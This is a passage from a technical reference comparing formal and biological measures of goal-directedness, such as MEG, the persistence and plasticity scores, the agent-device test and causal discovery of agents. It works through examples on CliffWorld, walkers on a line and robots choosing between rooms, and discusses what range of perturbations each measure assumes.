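MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental. Someone who gets all 20 questions wrong on a true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers. If MEG is left unsigned, that person's score is 13.9 nats, the same as for someone who gets every question right.

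The defence works if the question is whether the outcome has anything to do with what the system is pursuing, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a system protects people or harms them. For that purpose, the paper suggests multiplying MEG by the sign of the difference between the policy's expected utility and that of random action. The mouse that flees the cheese 80% of the time then scores −0.19. The paper uses the unsigned version for simplicity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which shares an author with the MEG paper, uses a scale that falls below zero when a model does worse than random.

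The correction has little effect when the utility function is unknown, because a broad class of utility functions normally includes the opposite of each one, and one of the two gives a positive score. The analyst then has to inspect the utility function that the algorithm found to learn whether the system is moving toward an outcome or away from it.

### Walking past a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on a laptop in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility scores, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigned a utility to each state,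 and the researchers averaged several runs with different random starting values.

In one experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and down the last column. For each goal size, they computed the optimal policy and its MEG.

| Goal squares | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
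| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four policies are optimal, so the fall in known-utility MEG doesn't reflect worse performance. MEG falls because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when more actions lead to it. Suppose, for example, that an agent can go in four directions and always goes north. If only north leads to the goal, MEG is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If north and east both do, the best model gives each a probability of one half, and MEG is 0.69. With three good directions it is 0.29, and with four it is zero.

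However, the known-utility score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 between three and four squares. The paper describes a decline and doesn't mention this increase.

Unknown-utility MEG stays between 32 and 36 because the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares even when others would also suffice. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path much better than the official reward does. In the four-direction example, using "going north" as the goal would keep the score at 1.39 however many directions led to the official goal. This freedom to choose a narrower goal after seeing the behaviour also makes unknown-utility scores sensitive to the choice of variables.

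In the first row, the unknown-utility score is 3.5 nats lower than the known-utility score. If the class of utility functions includes the true reward, that can't be correct, because the highest score in the class must be at least as high as the score for any one member. The network is probably flexible enough to represent the reward closely on a grid this small, so the search most likely stopped at a utility function that wasn't the best, which fits the warning that the score is only a lower bound. The gap is a rough guide to how far the other three averages could be from their true values, and it is larger than most of the differences between them.

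The other experiment added noise. An ε-greedy policy takes the best action except that, with probability ε, it picks an action at random.

| ε | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
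| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores approach zero as the policy becomes more random, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. MacDermott and colleagues say less about the size of the initial drop. With one goal square, the optimal policy scores 37.8, while a policy that acts at random a tenth of the time scores 2.4, even though it still makes the best move more than nine times in ten. In terms of evidence, the odds fall from more than ten quadrillion to one to about 11 to one.

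The drop probably occurs because an ε-greedy agent slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, and each slip there can lose a lot of utility. A soft-optimal agent would avoid such slips, so to get as little utility as the ε-greedy agent, it has to act almost at random much of the time. That makes it a poor predictor of an agent that nearly always makes the best move. The neural network can find a utility function under which the slips lose less, and the score is then 26.1. Low known-utility MEG can therefore mean that an agent has the goal but its mistakes don't follow the pattern that the models assume.

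The known-utility score is slightly higher at an ε of 0.9 than at 0.8. This may be numerical error, or the policy may have done worse than random movement, for instance by moving too unsteadily along the cliff edge. The table doesn't show which, because its scores have no sign.

### Use since 2024

MacDermott and colleagues planned to apply MEG inside neural networks by letting the utility function depend on a network's hidden states. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, or to have computed MEG for a large AI system. One likely reason is the difficulty of the calculation, which MacDermott and colleagues warn may be intractable in settings with many variables. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites MEG but instead compares a language model's moves in grid environments directly with an optimal policy. It then uses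 probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, to check whether that activity contains information about the goal before and after the model reasons.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticize MEG for treating one agent at a time, objecting that its underlying diagrams assume other agents' decisions don't affect an agent's utility. This objection is too strong, because an analyst can treat another mouse as part of the environment if its policy is fixed. The objection holds if the second mouse would adapt to the first one's policy. The second mouse would then behave differently against each model policy, and the calculation has no rule for determining how.

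*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the predictive idea to groups. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which one rational agent makes all the group's decisions, correctly predicts what the group does, including under intervention. The main example is the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues' algorithm could describe as either one agent or two. Neither the actor nor the critic pursues the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the system as a whole can count as an agent pursuing it, because the one-agent model is a valid simplification of the two-agent one.

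They mention MEG only as related work, and their basic definition requires fully rational responses, while MEG allows for degrees of competence. Their definition also needs an extra condition, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances. MEG needs no such condition, since every policy gets the same utility under a constant utility function and the score is therefore zero.

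## Do the biological and formal numbers measure the same thing?

P is a chance-corrected share of moves, MEG is a quantity of evidence in nats, and the agent-device test gives a probability. Researchers have applied these measures to different systems, so the published figures can't show whether the scores agree. To check, this reference computes them on the same small cases. The formulas and data below come from the papers, but the comparisons and calculations are this reference's own.

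### One choice on two scales

Suppose an entity is at a place where A moves are available and k of them bring it closer to its goal. A random mover makes a good move there with probability R = k/A. If the entity makes good moves with probability g, then

P = (g − R) / (1 − R)

MEG also needs a utility function. The simplest one assigns 1 to a good move and 0 to a bad one, which makes the entity's expected utility equal to g. The most random policy with that expected utility spreads probability g evenly over the k good moves and 1 − g evenly over the A − k bad ones. Each good move then has probability g/k, compared with 1/A under random action. The gain in log probability is ln(g/k) − ln(1/A), which is ln(g/R). For a bad move, the same steps give ln((1 − g)/(1 − R)). Weighting each gain by how often the entity makes that kind of move gives

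MEG = g ln(g/R) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − R))

So for a single choice of this kind, P and MEG depend on the same two numbers. The table applies both formulas to the mouse example from MacDermott and colleagues and to data from Lee and McShea.

| Case | g | R | P | MEG per move (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.193 |
| *E. coli*, band from 500 to 600 | 0.523 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
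| Volunteer's finger, 1 to 2 units from the heat | 0.654 | 0.379 | 0.44 | 0.155 |
| Volunteer's finger, 13 to 14 units from the heat | 0.400 | 0.517 | −0.24 | 0.027 |

The volunteer's MEG values are approximate because R is averaged over several grid points, which can only lower MEG. In the band nearest the heat, for example, R is 0.25 at points directly beside the source and 0.5 at points diagonal to it, if we ignore the edges of the plate. Treating the two kinds of point separately would raise the MEG value from 0.155 to about 0.166.

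At a fixed R, P and MEG both rise as g rises above chance, so they give the same ranking of entities. But P rises linearly with g, while MEG barely rises at first. For a small bias, MEG is roughly P²(1 − R)/(2R), or P²/2 when R is 0.5, so halving a small P cuts MEG to about a quarter. The volunteer's P near the heat is about ten times that of the bacteria, but his MEG is about 150 times theirs.

When two entities have different values of R, P and MEG can rank them in opposite orders. An entity that makes 90% good moves where R is 0.5 has a P of 0.8 and a MEG of 0.37 nats. One that makes 70% good moves where R is 0.25 has a lower P, 0.6, but a higher MEG, 0.45 nats. An entity that makes only good moves always has a P of 1, but its MEG is 0.69 nats where half the moves are good and 1.39 nats where a quarter are.

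Both scores also depend on how the analyst divides up the possible moves. On the grid, R may be 0.25 if the options are the four directions, but it becomes 0.5 if the only options are "closer" and "not closer". For an entity that makes 70% good moves, this change would lower P from 0.6 to 0.4 and MEG from 0.45 to 0.08. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a coarser or finer set of options can change MEG, and the same is true of P.

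### Sign, corners and longer records

The volunteer in the last row of the table moved toward the heat less often than expected by chance. His P is negative, but his MEG is positive without the optional sign correction. His MEG is 27 times that of the bacteria, though it comes from only ten moves.

Ten moves are too few for that score to mean much. If an analyst puts the observed share of good moves into the formula, a random mover watched for ten moves gets an average MEG of about 0.05, because chance errors in either direction raise it. These errors cancel on average in P. The estimate from recorded runs, which MacDermott and colleagues call unbiased, is unbiased only if the model is chosen in advance. Choosing the model that best fits the record raises the estimate, especially when the record is short.

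Consistent avoidance and consistent attraction get scores of equal size on both scales only when R is 0.5. If one move in four is good, an entity that always makes the good move has a P of 1 and an MEG of 1.39, while one that never makes it has a P of −0.33 and an unsigned MEG of 0.29. Never making the good move is weak evidence of avoidance because an entity moving at random also misses it three times in four.

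In the corner of a grid, where every move is good and R is 1, P is undefined. MEG is zero there because every policy has the same expected utility. These results are compatible, since neither provides evidence of goal-directedness. Corner moves don't affect a pooled P, because they add nothing to the total excess over chance or to the largest possible excess. They also add nothing to total MEG, but they lower its average per move.

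P is an average, so a longer record makes it more precise without making it larger, whereas MEG adds up over the decisions in a run. At 0.001 nats per half-second move, a bacterium would take about eight minutes to provide one nat of evidence, while the volunteer near the heat provided that much in six or seven moves. If we treat moves as independent, the 26,303 moves in the bacterial band add up to about 27 nats, and the volunteer's 136 moves in the nearest band to 21. The bacterial total is larger only because many more moves were recorded. To compare the strength of two entities' tendencies, we therefore need P or MEG per move. The total shows how confidently an observer can reject random movement.

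### Ten moves on a line

Applying the agent-device test requires a case with more than one starting point. In this example, a walker moves along a line of cells with a goal at cell 0. An experimenter releases it four cells to the left of the goal, and it takes four steps right to reach it. The experimenter then releases it six cells to the right, and it takes six steps left. All ten moves are correct, so P is 1. Each path is as short as possible, so Q is also 1. With a utility that counts correct moves, MEG is ln 2 per move, or 6.93 nats over the ten moves.

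In the test by Orseau and colleagues, suppose first that reaching cell 0 is the only candidate goal. The formula for agents then gives ten good moves out of ten a likelihood of 1/11. The likelihood for devices depends on what information they can use.

- A device with no sensory context has one set of probabilities for left and right wherever it is. Four steps right and six left have a likelihood of 4! × 6! / 11!, which is 1/2,310.
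- A device that remembers only its last move can learn to keep going in the same direction, but it still has to guess the first step after each release. Its likelihood is 1/6 for the two first steps, 1/4 for the three later steps right and 1/6 for the five later steps left, or 1/144 in all.
- A device that senses which side of the goal it is on can learn "right when on the left, left when on the right". Its likelihood is 1/5 × 1/7, or 1/35.

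With equal starting odds, the probability that the walker is an agent is 0.995 against the device with no context, 0.93 against the one with memory and 0.76 against the one that senses its side. The walker's behaviour is the same in all three comparisons, and so are P, Q and MEG. Richer devices lower the probability because they can explain the same behaviour better without a goal.

Starting on both sides is essential. If all ten moves were steps right from the left-hand side, the agent's likelihood would still be 1/11, but the device with no context would have the same likelihood, and the probability would be exactly 0.5. Sensing its side would not help a device that was only ever on one side. P would still be 1 and MEG 6.93 nats, even though a habit of always stepping right would produce the same record. If a walker with that habit were released from both sides, making four moves on the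 left and six on the right, only 40% of its moves would be good and P would fall to −0.2.

Lee and McShea's bacteria are in the one-sided position because the attractant's concentration always rose in the same direction along the channel. "Toward the goal" and "toward lower x" therefore describe the same moves. For N moves, G of them good, the formulas for the agent and the device with no context both give 1/[(N + 1) × C(N, G)], so the test would return 0.5 after 26,303 moves or a million. Chance remains a poor explanation for the data, but we can't tell from this record alone whether the bacteria were following the gradient or drifting in a fixed direction.

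### Adding candidate goals

So far the observer has known which goal to test. Orseau and colleagues divide the agent's starting weight equally among a finite set of candidate goals, so each extra candidate leaves less weight for the goal that fits. Suppose the extra candidates all lie beyond the stretch of line the walker covers. For each one, either the four steps right or the six steps left count as errors, and its likelihood is 1/2,310 in both cases. The next table gives the resulting probability that the walker is an agent.

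| Candidate goals | Against a device with no context | Against a device that senses its side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

With four candidate goals, as in Orseau and colleagues' experiment, a walker that never makes a mistake is slightly more likely to be a device than an agent, provided that devices can sense their side. This penalty is reasonable if the observer had no idea which goal to expect, but it would be a mistake to apply it when an experimenter has put food at cell 0 and wants to know whether the walker is seeking it.

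The penalty cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, so more data can outweigh it. With 40 correct moves from the left and 60 from the right, the probability against the side-sensing device would be 0.96 with one candidate and 0.86 with four. The probability recovers with more data because the device formula fits a separate error rate for each side, as it did for each forecast in the umbrella example.

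When the utility function is unknown, adding candidate utility functions can raise MEG but never lower it. Adding candidates doesn't change P, because the analyst has to name the goal before counting any moves.

### What each score is compared with

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. P and MEG both use random movement, while the agent-device test uses "devices", which are rules that can learn regularities. If we replaced the devices with a fair coin, the walker's ten moves would have a likelihood of 1/1,024, and the agent's advantage would be ln(1,024/11), or 4.53 nats, compared with a MEG of 6.93. The remaining difference of ln 11, or 2.40 nats, arises because Orseau and colleagues average over every possible error rate, while MEG uses the best level of competence. The two formal measures are therefore closely related when they share a baseline.

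Some studies of AI systems use no chance baseline. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the share of a language model's moves that were optimal, which is Lee and McShea's G/N without the correction for chance. In one set of tests, the share was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in mazes without loops. At every point in such a maze, one of the four moves is optimal, so the chance rate R is 0.25 and the corrected score P is about 0.55. In an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal when the goal is in a different row and column from the model, so a random move is more likely to be optimal. The difference between the two raw shares therefore reflects both the model's skill and the different chance rates.

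"Optimal" here means the shortest route through the maze. Lee and McShea measured straight-line distance in their human experiment, so a correct step around a wall could count as a bad move.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* keeps the random baseline and changes the upper end of the scale. Its score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the system's abilities − random performance)

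If performance is the share of good moves and the system could make only good moves, this equals P. If the bacteria's swimming mechanism allowed at most 55% good moves (an illustrative figure), their score would rise from 0.045 to about 0.45. P doesn't distinguish an entity that pursues its goal weakly from one that does as well as its body allows.

The paper estimates ability from simpler tasks. For example, it tests how accurately a language model can estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, then simulates how well a model with that accuracy should do at building the tallest tower from two blocks. The models took fewer measurements per block when estimating height was only a step toward building the tower, and most built worse towers than their abilities allowed. Two models scored very highly for use of ability on a planning task that neither could do perfectly. These results,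 from models available in early 2025, show that how well a model performs can differ from how fully it uses its ability. But the estimate of ability depends on the models trying their best at the simpler tasks, which the paper has to assume.

### Why plasticity has no direct counterpart

Q compares the length of a path with that of the shortest possible path. None of the three formal methods reports that comparison, though inefficiency can affect their results indirectly.

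On a line with equal steps, the number of errors fixes the path length, because each wrong step adds two moves, itself and the one that undoes it. If the walker starts four cells to the left and its first step is the wrong way, it needs six moves, of which five are good. P is then 2/3, and so is Q if the ratio of path length to distance is the same from other starting points. The detour also lowers the agent's likelihood for that run from 1/5 to 1/42. The error therefore affects the result of the agent-device test, but the test combines it with all the other evidence. The triangle's slow trip to the blue balloon corresponds to a Q of about 0.55, yet its probability of being an agent was almost 1.

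MEG can be the same for a walker that takes a detour and one that doesn't. Suppose the utility is 1 if the walker reaches the goal within six moves, whatever it does afterwards, and 0 otherwise. From four cells away, eight of the 64 possible sequences of six moves succeed. A walker that always goes straight to the goal and one that always takes the same single wrong step both have an expected utility of 1. The most random policy with that expected utility chooses evenly among the eight successful sequences. Both walkers therefore have a MEG of ln(64/8), or 2.08 nats, although one reaches the goal in four moves and the other takes six.

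An analyst can make path length matter by including it in the utility function. The CliffWorld reward does this by subtracting 1 for every step spent outside the goal. The utility can also include the size of moves. Suppose a walker can move one or three cells forward or back, and it always moves one cell forward. All its moves are good, so P is 1, and with a utility that counts good moves, MEG is 0.69 nats per move. If the utility is instead the distance gained, MEG falls to 0.10, because a very random policy could make the same average progress. With that utility, a walker that always moves three cells forward would score 1.39. A utility based on distance gained is close to Lee and McShea's suggestion of weighting moves by how good they are.

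Even so, the result is a different quantity from Q, because the analyst decides how much a longer path costs.

Scoring path length against a chance baseline doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a random walker starts four cells from the goal, and a wall on the same side, ten cells from the goal, turns it back. It needs 64 steps on average to reach the goal. If random performance scores 0 and the shortest path scores 1, a walker that takes six steps instead of four scores (64 − 6)/(64 − 4), or 0.97. If the wall is 100 cells from the goal, the random average rises to 784 steps and the score to 0.997. As the wall moves farther away, the score for any path of fixed length approaches 1, while the detour's ratio of shortest to actual length stays at 0.67.

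The grid experiments with the language model use the shortest path only to set a time limit, ending each run after 1.5 times that length. This removes runs in which the model goes back and forth between the same cells, but it also hides how inefficient a slow success would have been. No successful run can have a ratio of shortest to actual path length below 0.67, so these data can't give a fair estimate of Q. A fair estimate would need every run to continue until it reached the goal, as Lee and McShea did with the volunteer, with any run that never got there reported separately.

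## What range of perturbations does each measure assume?

The language-model experiments stopped runs when they reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. This limit changed which conditions the results covered without changing any formula. Every measure depends on similar choices, which experimenters make when they build the apparatus or clean the data. The system under test also affects the range of perturbations, because an observer can score only the situations the system gets into.

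### Positions and starting distances

P has no term for a perturbation, so the range of perturbations it assumes is the set of places where the entity moves, each weighted by the number of moves made there. P suits disturbances that are already over. In one of Lee and McShea's examples, the noise of passing whales draws a homing torpedo off course, and the torpedo heads for the target ship again once the noise is gone. While the whales are audible, the torpedo is in a different sound field, and the analyst would have to correct for the noise or calculate a separate P.

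In the bacterial recordings, the camera's field of view limited the range of attractant concentrations. Across the recorded stretch, the concentration ran from about 43% to 60% of the chamber's 200 μM on the first day and from about 48% to 66% on the third, so the values of P describe the bacteria only at middling concentrations. Lee and McShea judged the difference between days negligible and pooled the recordings, which makes each band's P an average over days as well as places. For positions between 100 and 200, P was 0.011 on the first day, 0.052 on the second and 0.022 on the third. This spread is wider than the spread across the nine central bands in the pooled data, though chance could explain part of it.

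In the human data, overall P depends on the mix of starting positions. P was 0.43 for moves that began within four units of the source, about where the volunteer first felt warmth (3.92 units on average), and 0.20 for moves that began farther out. Over all his moves P was 0.31, because 45% of them began within four units. If a larger plate had led him to make twice as many outer moves with the same success rates, his overall P would have been 0.27, even though he was searching in the same way. Calculating P separately for each distance band avoids this problem if the band edges are well placed. A band from three to five units would have mixed many moves that were guided by heat with many that weren't.

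Q depends on starting distances. The volunteer's starting distance varied only because the researchers moved the heat source. He started at the centre of the grid, so the source could be at most 8.9 units away. For the finishing line at 300, the bacteria's starting points ranged from 300 to 400, in groups ten units wide.

Linear regression through the origin then weights these groups very unequally. The fitted slope is an average of the groups' ratios of path length to distance, weighted by the square of the distance. If each group is plotted at its midpoint, the farthest of the ten gets 27% of the total weight and the nearest less than 0.1%. But Lee and McShea acknowledge that bacteria starting farther away were less likely to reach the line before the recording ended. The fit therefore depends most on the groups whose completed tracks are least representative.

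### The recorded history

The agent-device test uses the recorded history without adjustment, so whoever records the history sets the range of perturbations. Each step counts once, and a context that the system never enters has no effect on the device formula. The final probability doesn't show whether anything disturbed the system during that history.

Orseau and colleagues note that in the most general version of their test, the effect of the observer's prior bias fades quickly as the history grows. This result concerns predictions along the path the system actually takes. A long record of undisturbed behaviour can make those predictions very accurate without showing what the system would have done after a disturbance.

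Their experimental formulas show how much one disturbance can add. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right across open ground, toward a balloon straight ahead that is the only candidate goal. The agent likelihood is 1/11 and the device likelihood is 1/286, so the odds are 26 to 1 in favour of "agent". After 100 such steps the odds would be about 1,750 to 1, even though a habit of going right would explain every step. The odds rise only because the device formula has more probabilities to learn, as in the umbrella example.

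Now suppose that after five steps the experimenter moves the triangle to the far side of the balloon, and the triangle takes five steps back to the left. The agent likelihood is still 1/11, but the device likelihood falls to 1/17,640, so the odds become about 1,600 to 1. This single displacement changes the odds nearly as much as 90 extra undisturbed steps would. It is also better evidence than those extra steps, because a habit of going right can't explain the steps to the left. The probability alone doesn't show whether the history contains a displacement or just a longer undisturbed run, so a reader also needs to know what disturbances occurred.

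### Changes that the system can learn about

In causal discovery, the range is the set of mechanism settings that the experimenter tries. These settings are not weighted, because a single change of policy is enough to establish an arrow. Kenton and colleagues require that the settings change which policy is best and that the system can respond to the change. Making the ice slightly more slippery fails the first requirement because the mouse's best policy stays the same, and moving the cheese fails the second if the mouse has no way to find out.

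A positive result is much less sensitive to the range of perturbations than a negative one. Suppose an agent would change its policy in only 1% of the possible settings. An experimenter who tried 20 settings at random would have about an 82% chance of seeing no change and wrongly concluding that the agent doesn't respond. The correctness theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, which few experimenters could do outside a simulation.

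Trying more settings can increase or reduce the number of agents the method finds. An arrow counts as terminal only if it disappears under every way of cutting off the decision's effects. A wider search could find a way that leaves the arrow in place, and the algorithm would then stop labelling the variable a decision.

The range also includes how long the experimenter waits for a response. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep following its old rule, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, if a trained AI system's policy no longer changes, they count the training process as part of the agent. An experimenter who waits an hour can therefore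 reach a different conclusion about the same device than one who waits for the next product design.

### Situations that the policy brings about

MEG is averaged over runs of the policy being scored, so each situation is weighted by how often the policy reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can therefore get arbitrarily different scores. For example, policies that differ only in their first action may spend the rest of their time in different situations.

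For example, suppose a robot can enter a red room or a blue room. In either room it makes ten choices between two levers, one of which earns a point each time. The robot always pulls the winning lever in the red room and pulls levers at random in the blue room. Two copies of this robot differ only at the entrance, where one always chooses red and the other blue. Their policies agree in 20 of the 21 possible situations.

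The robot that enters the red room earns ten points and has a MEG of 6.93 nats for earning points. The other robot earns five points on average, as a completely random policy would, and its MEG is zero. With 100 choices in each room, the scores would be 69.3 nats and zero. Each score correctly describes the behaviour that occurs, but we could predict little from either score about what the robots would do in an unfamiliar room.

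MacDermott and colleagues proposed using interventions to separate true goals from spurious ones, but left this to future work. Jørgensen and colleagues' later account of collective agency comes close to this by requiring a one-agent model to predict correctly under intervention, but it doesn't produce a graded score.

An interventional version would need both a set of conditions and a rule for combining them. Suppose an experimenter ignores the robots' choices at the entrance and puts each robot in the red room on half the runs and in the blue room on the rest. If one model has to predict behaviour in both rooms, each robot scores 1.31 nats. If the experimenter scores each room separately and averages the results, each robot scores 3.47 nats. Both rules remove the difference between the robots, but the score they share depends on which rule is used.

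Scoring each condition separately can make behavior look goal-directed when it isn't, which is a good reason to prefer a single model for all conditions. For the mouse that always goes left, a single model covering both placements of the cheese correctly gives a MEG of zero. Scoring each placement separately would give 0.69 both times, because unsigned MEG treats consistent failure like consistent success. The average would then make the mouse look strongly directed at cheese.

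### Accounts that state the range

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) includes the range of perturbations in its definition of an optimising system. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations along the way.

A simple example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing its estimate x with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 10, its next estimates are 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44 and 1.4145, which is close to the true value of about 1.4142. If someone overwrites the estimate with 50 partway through, the program still reaches the same answer. Overwriting it with a negative number would make the program converge to −1.4142 instead, and changing the 2 in the formula to a 3 would make it find the square root of 3. The basin for the positive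 root therefore includes every positive estimate but not the change to the formula.

Stating a basin makes the claim easy to check, but it doesn't determine how to weight the starting points. Positive numbers make up half the number line but may be the only numbers users ever enter, so the program succeeds from either half of its starting points or all of them, depending on the weighting. Kenton and colleagues also object that Flint's definition doesn't show which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint proposes a further property, redirectability, but Kenton and colleagues doubt that it can identify decisions in a causal graph, because changing almost any variable alters the outcome.

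*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) states its range as part of a theorem. The paper considers tasks in which an agent's decision directly affects its utility but doesn't change its surroundings. One of its examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk.

The agent has to cope with every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable based only on that variable's own value, for instance by fixing it at a constant, adding a set amount to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies several such changes with given probabilities. The range also includes hiding some of the agent's information. It excludes changes to the agent's objective, the addition of new variables, and biases in which cases the agent sees.

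After each shift, the agent's regret, which is the gap between its expected utility and the best that any policy could achieve, must be at most δ. The same bound applies whether the conditions are common or rare. The agent also knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs for it would also be necessary if the agent did not know which shift had occurred.

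For almost all such tasks, an observer who knows the agent's policy after every shift can provably reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for a small regret bound δ, its error grows in proportion to δ. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as those where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average.

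The neighbour with the umbrella shows how the reconstruction works. With her earlier utilities (10 for staying dry with nothing to carry, 7 for staying dry with an umbrella and 0 for getting soaked) and no forecast, she should take the umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.3. Suppose it normally rains on 10% of mornings, so she leaves it at home. An experimenter then makes it rain on some fraction of mornings, chosen at random, and tells her the fraction. She starts taking her umbrella when the fraction passes 2/9, because the total probability of rain is then 0.3. An observer who knows her utilities can work backward from 2/9 to the normal probability of 0.1 without weather records.

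If she tolerates a regret of up to 0.3, she might switch when the total probability of rain is anywhere between 0.27 and 0.33. The observer's estimate of the normal probability would then fall between about 0.06 and 0.14.

If a shift makes success impossible, an agent incurs no regret by failing, because even the best policy would fail, whereas the biological score P could drop to zero under the same conditions.

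The theorem takes the utility function as known and shows what an agent must have learned if it performs well across the whole range of shifts, so it doesn't measure goal-directedness. The range is also very large. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much. In a 2025 follow-up, Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt varied the goals instead of the environment. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

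### Is there a privileged range?

All these ranges depend on someone's choice or on the system's own behaviour. If one range were correct for each system, disagreements between the scores might be easier to settle. Philosophers have faced a similar problem in defining dispositions, such as fragility, and Tugby compares the two debates in detail.

On a simple definition, a wire is live if current would flow through it on contact with a conductor. This definition fails if a machine would switch off the power at the instant of contact, because the wire is live before anything touches it but no current would flow. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink. Tugby's parallel is a cat that is crouching at a mousehole, trying to catch a mouse, and whose owner would offer it salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then lose interest and never catch the mouse, even though it had been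 trying to.

Other interferences block the result without changing the system. Boron rods, for example, absorb radiation and prevent a chain reaction that uranium would otherwise undergo. Similarly, unusual shadows might repeatedly disorient a bird of prey and make it miss its target. If the range of perturbations included many such conditions, a goal-directed system would look aimless.

Tugby argues that if the definition requires success only when there are no obstacles, it is hard to keep it from being empty. Nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is simply whatever prevents success, the definition requires only that the system would reach its goal unless something stopped it, which is true of any system and any outcome.

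Tugby also mentions a more promising proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, that an object has a disposition if it would produce the characteristic effect in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Applied to goals, this would let a system fail in a few strange conditions and still qualify as having the goal. But someone would have to decide which cases are relevant, how to count them and what proportion is suitable, and choosing a perturbation range requires the same decisions.

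Tugby explores the alternative that goal-directedness is a real property that explains how a system would behave under various conditions. The cat could then have its goal regardless of what its owner would do with the salmon. The definition wouldn't depend on any particular range of conditions, but a researcher measuring goal-directedness would still have to choose the conditions in which to look for evidence of it.

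A measure could privilege the system's normal environment, meaning the conditions in which an organism evolved or for which a machine was designed. This would exclude most contrived interferences and give common conditions more weight than rare ones. It also seems fair, because an experimenter who defeats a *Portia* spider with an arrangement of lines it would never meet in nature has learned something about how the spider works, but not that it is bad at catching prey.

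However, a system's goal is often hardest to identify under normal conditions, as with the plankton in an ordinary lake and the neighbour in the town where it never rains. An observer can tell two goals apart only in conditions where they require different behaviour, and those conditions may never occur naturally.

It is also unclear what counts as normal for many systems. Tugby explains that philosophers in Nagel's tradition treat goal-directedness as a property a system has now, whatever its history. A system that formed by accident could therefore be goal-directed, but there would be no evolved or intended environment in which to test it. A designer's intentions don't settle what is normal for a machine either, since a weapon can be organised so that it targets people its designer never meant to harm. Reductionists have a further reason not to rely on intentions, since these are themselves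 a kind of goal.

A normal range of conditions is also poorly suited to AI safety. Kenton and colleagues are concerned with goal-directed behaviour that becomes harmful outside the conditions designers anticipated. Weighting conditions by how often they normally occur would give the least weight to those that matter most for safety.

The best range of perturbations probably depends on the purpose of the measurement, so the same system may need more than one. Normal conditions are right for estimating how well a bacterium finds food in its habitat, but finding out which cue it follows requires unusual conditions that separate the possible cues. Someone checking whether a machine is safe needs to know its worst result across a stated range, because an average could hide one dangerous failure. A score is hard to interpret unless its range is published with it.

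| Measure or account | Perturbations that count | Weights | Who or what sets the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (P) | Every position from which the entity moves | Number of moves from each position | The apparatus, the analyst's filters and bands, and the entity's own movement |
| Plasticity (Q) | Starting distances of the runs that reach the goal | Square of the starting distance, applied to the median for each group | The experimenter and the length of the recording |
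| Agent-device test | Situations in the recorded history | One for each step | Whoever produces and selects the history |
| Causal discovery | Changes of mechanism that the system can learn about | None, since one response establishes an arrow | The experimenter, including how long to wait for a response |
| MEG | Situations that the policy leads to | How often the policy leads to them | The policy itself, within the environment that the analyst chooses |
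| Flint's optimising systems | Starting points in the basin of attraction and disturbances along the way | None stated | Whoever specifies the basin and the targets |
| Richens and Everitt's regret bound | All mixtures of local interventions, with the agent informed of each | None, since the bound must hold for every one | The conditions of the theorem |

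## Do the formal measures exclude a ball in a bowl or a rock that happens to block a pipe?

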